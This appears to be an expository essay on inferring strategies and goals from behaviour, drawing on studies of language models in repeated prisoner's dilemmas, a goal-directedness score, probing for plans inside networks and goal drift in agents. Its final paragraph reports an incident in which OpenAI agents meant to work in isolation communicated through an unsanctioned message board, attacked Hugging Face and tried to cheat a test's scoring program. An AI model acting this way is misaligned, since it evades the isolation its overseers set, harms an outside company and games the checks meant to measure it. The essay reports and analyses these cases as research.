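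The method requires a short list of candidate strategies. It assumes that each player follows one of them throughout, but makes the opposite move by mistake in a fraction $\gamma$ of rounds. If strategy $k$ agrees with player $i$'s moves in $m$ of $n$ rounds, the probability of those moves under $k$ is

$$P_i(k) = (1-\gamma)^m\,\gamma^{\,n-m}.$$

The researcher then finds the error rate $\gamma$ and the shares $\pi_k$ of the strategies that make all the players' records most probable, by maximising

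$$\sum_i \ln \sum_k \pi_k P_i(k).$$

Suppose an opponent defects once, in round 2 of 5, and a player's own moves are C, C, D, C, C. With an error rate of 0.1, the candidates compare as follows:

| Candidate | Rounds that agree | Probability of the record |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 5 | 0.590 |
| Always cooperate | 4 | 0.066 |
| Grim trigger | 3 | 0.007 |

If the three strategies are equally common in the group, there is an 89% chance that this player uses tit-for-tat. But if the opponent never defects and the player always cooperates, the record has a probability of 0.590 under all three strategies, so it doesn't favour any of them.

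The method can't detect a strategy that is missing from the list. It also can't detect a change of strategy, because it assumes that each player keeps the same one throughout. A player who switches from tit-for-tat to constant defection halfway through will look like a grim-trigger player or one who makes many mistakes. A researcher who suspects a change can fit the early and late games separately, or add the switching strategy to the list.

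In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) applied the method to OpenAI's language model GPT-5.2, which played against 180 people. Each person played seven games, and after each round there was an 80% chance of another. One group couldn't talk to the model, another could chat with it before the first round of each game, and a third could chat before every round. The table gives the model's estimated shares for three of the six candidate strategies, and the proportion of rounds that came after a defection in the same game.

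| | No chat | Chat before first round | Chat before every round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 90% | 47% | 64% |
| Grim trigger | 8% | 43% | 0% |
| Always cooperate | 0% | 5% | 23% |
| Rounds after a defection | 47% | 16% | 16% |

Anwar and Georgalos don't believe that the model plays a different mix of strategies when people can talk to it, even though these figures suggest it does. In every condition, the model cooperated in the first round of at least about 90% of games. But the people cooperated in 49% of rounds without chat and about 85% with it, so the model faced very different histories. Only rounds after a defection can distinguish the candidate strategies, and there were few of these with chat.

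GPT-5.2 may instead follow one strategy in every condition, with messages counted as part of the history. None of the six candidate strategies takes messages into account, so the method would report this single strategy as a different mixture in each condition.

The estimates for people need the same caution. With chat before every round, about 40% of people played tit-for-tat against another person, but none did against the model. Against the model, the most common strategy was to always cooperate, also at about 40%. However, the people who faced the model saw fewer defections, so there is less evidence of how they would have responded to one.

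Players' statements about what they will do do not fill this gap well, because they are least reliable for the situations that high cooperation makes rare. In the games with the model, players who announced that they would cooperate conditionally kept their word in 94% to 98% of the cases that tested it, but they carried out threats to punish in only half of 108 cases.

### Language models in repeated games

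A simpler approach is to measure how often a model cooperates after each kind of move by its opponent. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) did this for 25 models in a set of games, including a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs. The prompt labelled the two options with neutral letters and stated the number of rounds.

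Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The two models faced different opponents, because Affonso tested most of the larger models only against fixed strategies, and only once per pairing. This can't explain the gap, though. GPT-5 Nano cooperated less than 2.7% of the time even in round 1, before it had seen any move, while Claude Opus 4.6 almost always did. The table gives cooperation rates for these two models and Gemini 3 Pro:

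| Model | After opponent cooperates | After opponent defects | In round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | below 2.7% |

Affonso compares Claude Opus 4.6 to tit-for-tat and the Gemini 3 models to grim trigger, because the Gemini models hardly ever cooperate after a defection. But tit-for-tat never cooperates right after a defection either. The two strategies differ when an opponent returns to cooperation after defecting, and these rates combine that case with opponents who have cooperated all along. Gemini's lower figure in the first column might come from continuing to defect after an opponent returns to cooperation, or from unprovoked defections, including those in round 10.

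Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54% of the time in each of the first nine rounds and never in the tenth and last, when its opponent could no longer retaliate. A single strategy can prescribe this abrupt change, since the round number is part of the history. Telling the model that there will be twelve rounds should move the drop in cooperation to round 12 if the model is responding to the end of the game, but leave it at round 10 if the model has merely learned to defect in that round.

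Affonso suggests that the Claude models may value cooperation for its own sake, since they often still cooperate in round 10, but he acknowledges that they may just not be inclined to work backwards from the end. The 56.9% figure probably understates how often Claude Opus 4.6 cooperates with a cooperative partner at the end, because it includes games against opponents that were defecting.

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, varied the length of the game instead. They entered older models in tournaments against ten classic strategies and told each model the probability that the match would end after any given round. The two stronger models cooperated at the following rates:

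| Chance of ending after each round | 10% | 25% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 77% | 2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 88% | 87% | 96% |

Defecting against grim trigger scores higher than cooperating if the chance of another round is below 50%, so in theory, cooperation can be sustained in the first two columns but not in the third. Gemini's behaviour fits this closely, whereas GPT-4o mini cooperated most when the incentive to do so was weakest. Gemini ended the third tournament with 16 of the 24 places.

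This is better evidence about strategy than a single cooperation rate, because it includes a change in the game that the models were told about. But Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, and successful strategies gained places in the population as each tournament went on. By the end of the third tournament, Gemini was playing only copies of itself and a version of tit-for-tat that opens with a defection. GPT-4o mini was eliminated after two of the five phases, so its figure comes from a more cooperative population.

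Other changes to the prompt should make no difference in theory. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, had each of five models play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. The models had to minimise penalties, which were 2 each for mutual cooperation and 6 each for mutual defection; a lone defector got 0 and the other player 10. Han and colleagues then multiplied all the penalties by the same number, from 0.01 to 1,000, which changes neither a player's best replies nor the equilibria.

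In 10,000 games, cooperation nevertheless changed substantially with the scale, often in opposite directions for different models. A line in the prompt also told each player that it was cooperative or selfish. When no penalty exceeded 1, all five models cooperated more if told they were selfish. This reversed at larger scales for the Claude and Gemini models.

The effect of scale also depended on the language of the prompt. This result is harder to interpret, because the Arabic and Chinese prompts described the outcomes as penalties but told the models to maximise a reward. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) varies the wording within one language. It compares a standard prisoner's dilemma prompt with a moralised one that has the same payoffs but describes the options as cooperating fairly or exploiting the other person for personal gain.

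In game theory these are all the same game, and its histories contain only moves. A language model's history also includes the prompt, so a cooperation rate measured with one prompt may not predict what happens with another. Han and colleagues report only which of four simple strategies each record most resembles. They do not claim to have identified the models' strategies, because several of the four often fit the same ten rounds.

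### Scoring how well a goal predicts behaviour

A strategy describes what a system does in each situation, but people also want to know what it is trying to achieve. Kulveit borrows a test from Daniel Dennett, known as the *intentional stance*, by which we may ascribe a goal to a system to the extent that this helps us predict its behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues turned this idea into a score, *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, which measures how much better we can predict a system's policy by assuming the system pursues a goal than by assuming it chooses at random.

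To calculate it, one needs a model of what somebody with the goal would do. Assuming perfect choices would be too strict, since an agent can pursue a goal clumsily. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every level of success an agent could have and, for each, take the most random policy that achieves it. For a single decision with utility function $U$, these policies have the form

$$\pi_\beta(d) = \frac{e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid d]}}{\sum_{d'} e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid d']}}.$$

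If $\beta$ is 0, the choice is random. As $\beta$ grows, the better option becomes more and more likely. The score of the actual policy $\pi$ uses whichever $\beta$ predicts it best:

$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_\beta\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\log_2 \pi_\beta(D) - \log_2 \frac{1}{n}\right],$$

where $D$ is the decision and $n$ is the number of options. Logarithms to base 2 give the score in bits. If there are several decisions, one adds up their terms.

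Suppose an agent has one choice between a better and a worse option. If it always takes the better one, a very large $\beta$ predicts this with probability 1, and the score is $\log_2 1 - \log_2 \tfrac12 = 1$ bit. If it takes the better option 70% of the time, the best prediction is also 70%, and the score is

$$0.7\log_2 0.7 + 0.3\log_2 0.3 + 1 \approx 0.12.$$

An agent that is right 70% of the time gets only about an eighth of the full score, because random choice is right half the time. Agents that are right 80% and 90% of the time get 0.28 and 0.53 bits.

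A policy that always takes the worse option also scores 1 bit, since it is just as predictable from the goal. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such policies a negative score instead. The score grows with the number of decisions. A hundred separate choices in which the agent takes the better option 70% of the time add up to about 12 bits, while ten perfect choices add up to 10. The total therefore measures the amount of evidence for the goal, not the agent's competence.

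Multiplying the utilities by ten doesn't affect the score, because a $\beta$ one tenth as large gives the same predictions. All ten of Han and colleagues' payoff scales would therefore count as the same goal under a measure of this kind. A language model's score could still differ between scales, because its behaviour changes with the scale.

### What the score takes for granted

The score depends on the goal one tests and on the environment in which one tests it. Suppose a mouse always goes right, wherever the cheese is. Its score for wanting cheese changes with how often the cheese is on the right, while its score for wanting to be on the right stays the same:

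| Cheese is on the right | Score for getting cheese | Score for being on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 90% of the time | 0.53 bits | 1 bit |
| Half the time | 0 bits | 1 bit |

If the cheese was always on the right, nobody could tell from this score whether the mouse was trying to reach the cheese or just go right. Moving the cheese would help distinguish the two goals, much as defecting against a player helps distinguish tit-for-tat from always cooperate.

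When the goal is unknown, one can search a class of utility functions for the one that best predicts the behaviour. If the class is too broad, the result is trivial, because any policy that never randomises gets the maximum score for the "goal" of doing exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say it wouldn't be very insightful to score a language model for wanting to produce the text it produces.

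They tested both versions in a small grid world where an agent has to reach a goal while avoiding a cliff. They enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four and scored the best policy each time. The score for the true reward fell, because more policies do well by accident when the goal is easier. The score from the search stayed high, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares and the search found a narrower goal made up of just those squares.

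The score also depends on the researcher's causal model. A system scores zero for any goal it can't influence in the model, so if the researcher leaves out the route by which it affects something, the score can't identify that thing as a goal. The score can also make a means look like an end. If a system's decisions affect a final goal only through some intermediate variable, its score for that variable is at least as high as its score for the final goal. An agent that earns money only to buy food will therefore score at least as high for money as for food, provided that money is its only way to get food.

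*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that such ambiguities are hard to resolve and that a workable measure will have to involve simulations of social practices. MacDermott and colleagues largely avoid this objection by making a more limited claim, treating the score as the evidence that a particular set of variables provides. They suggest that interventions may separate real goals from accidental ones, because a real goal should still predict behaviour when circumstances change. They also think that looking inside a network could help, though in 2024 they considered the methods for this immature.

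### Plans inside a network

Two networks can compute the same moves differently, so some researchers look for plans and beliefs in a network's internal activity. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), for example, has a language model play a prisoner's dilemma against five fixed strategies. The prompt names neither the game nor the opponent's strategy, and the hypothesis is that the model must build a representation of its opponent from the moves.

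A common tool is a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to predict some fact from a network's activity. Bush and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used probes on a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player can't pull boxes, so a careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. The network had learned from rewards alone, with no built-in model of the game or search procedure.

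For each square of the board, the probes predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Together, these predictions formed a route for the player and the boxes. Bush and colleagues then altered the network's activity to represent a different route, and this changed the moves the network made.

The second step is what makes this evidence of a plan. Successful probes show that the activity contains information about future moves. This would also be true if the network worked out each move afresh from the board and the apparent plan were a by-product. The board would then determine both the activity and the moves, and the two would be correlated although neither affected the other. Let $R$ be the route that the activity represents and $D$ the next move. For a by-product on a given board,

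$$P(D \mid \text{do}(R = r)) = P(D),$$

where $\text{do}(R=r)$ means that a researcher sets the route to $r$ and leaves the board alone. If the network really uses the route, changing it changes the probability of the next move.

An intervention can also mislead, because a large enough disturbance may change a network's moves simply by disrupting it. Researchers should therefore compare its effect with that of an equally large random change, and check whether the new moves fit the plan the intervention was meant to produce or are merely different.

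Even a successful intervention doesn't show how the network arrived at its plan. It might have compared several routes or recalled a familiar one. As further evidence on this question, Bush and colleagues report that the network became better at using extra computing time at about the same stage of training as the plans appeared, and that the plans formed in a way that resembled a search running forwards and backwards at once.

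Researchers at Anthropic reported a similar experiment on the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku in March 2025. Before the model began the second line of a rhyming couplet, its internal activity already represented possible rhymes, such as "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed this activity, the model ended the line with a different rhyme. When they inserted activity representing "green", it wrote a line leading up to "green". The interventions also changed the words before the rhyme, which wouldn't have happened if the model had chosen the final word only on reaching it.

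This is good evidence that the model sometimes plans a few words ahead, but weaker evidence of how often language models plan, partly because the researchers' methods gave satisfying explanations for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. It also doesn't establish commitment in Bratman's sense, which would require checking whether the network kept to its route or rhyme after a slightly better one became available.

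### Goal drift and changes of means

An agent may gradually stop following its instructions over a long task. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) gave language-model agents a goal and then exposed them to competing goals. In some tests, the agents first had to pursue another goal as a means to the original one. Arike and colleagues define *goal drift* as a tendency to depart from a neutral baseline under these conditions.

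All the agents drifted from their goal to some extent, some much more than others. They drifted most over long periods that required them to adapt and when something in their surroundings pushed them towards another goal. The best agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens (word fragments) in the hardest setting.

This definition concerns behaviour, so it doesn't require the agent to have acquired a new goal. Suppose engineers tell an agent to reduce a firm's emissions and to spend the first twenty rounds earning money for this by trading shares. In round 21 it should start spending the money, but it goes on buying the most profitable shares. Perhaps profit has become its goal. It might also think that it still needs more money to reduce emissions, or it might just be repeating what it did before. Two experiments can separate these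 explanations, as long as the agent knows about each change:

| Why it keeps buying | Money can no longer reduce emissions | Another share becomes more profitable |
|---|---|---|
| Profit is now its goal | Keeps buying | Buys the new share |
| It is still raising money to reduce emissions | Stops buying | Buys the new share |
| It is repeating earlier moves | Keeps buying | Buys the old share |

A goal-directedness score on its own wouldn't do this, because it can confuse means with ends.

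Arike and colleagues found evidence for the third explanation. As the record of an agent's earlier actions and observations got longer, the agent became more inclined to continue patterns in it, and this contributed to drift. So at least part of the drift they measured is closer to a habit than to a new goal. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), a follow-up to their work, also argues that pressure from the context can undermine an agent's goals. To measure this pressure directly, a researcher could give an agent the record of another agent that had already drifted and check whether the first agent drifts in the same direction.

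These agents' weights stay fixed during a task, so one can also describe drift as a single policy that responds differently to long records than to short ones. The term is still useful to engineers, because a test that covers only the first hour won't show what the policy does in the tenth. But if drift is described this way, retraining may be a better remedy than repeating the original instruction, or shortening the record may be enough.

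### Purpose in written reasoning

Language models often write out their reasoning, which seems a more direct way to learn what they are trying to do. Payne and Alloui-Cros collected almost 32,000 explanations from their models. They argue that the models actually used this reasoning, because it was often about the length of the match or the opponent's likely strategy and was clearly related to the moves. Affonso likewise found that the Gemini 3 models wrote about trust and reputation until round 9 and about strategy and defection in round 10.

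As with probes, though, the reasoning could correlate with the moves without affecting them. The model might settle on a move first and then write reasoning to fit it. A researcher could test this by editing the reasoning before the model chooses, for instance by replacing "this is the last round" with "there are five rounds left". If the model still defects, the original sentence probably wasn't the reason.

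Investigators of real incidents seldom have much time to run such tests. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation communicated through an unsanctioned message board during a test of hacking skills, and many of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI trying to understand why. The agents could have broken in to steal the test's answers or to learn how its scoring program worked. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to understand the scoring program. The order of events fits this: according to Greenblatt (2026), the agents found a general way to cheat within four hours and then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept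 it. But noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that 7% of the transcripts examined were spoofed, so the investigators had to judge which records were genuine before using them as evidence of what the agents wanted.
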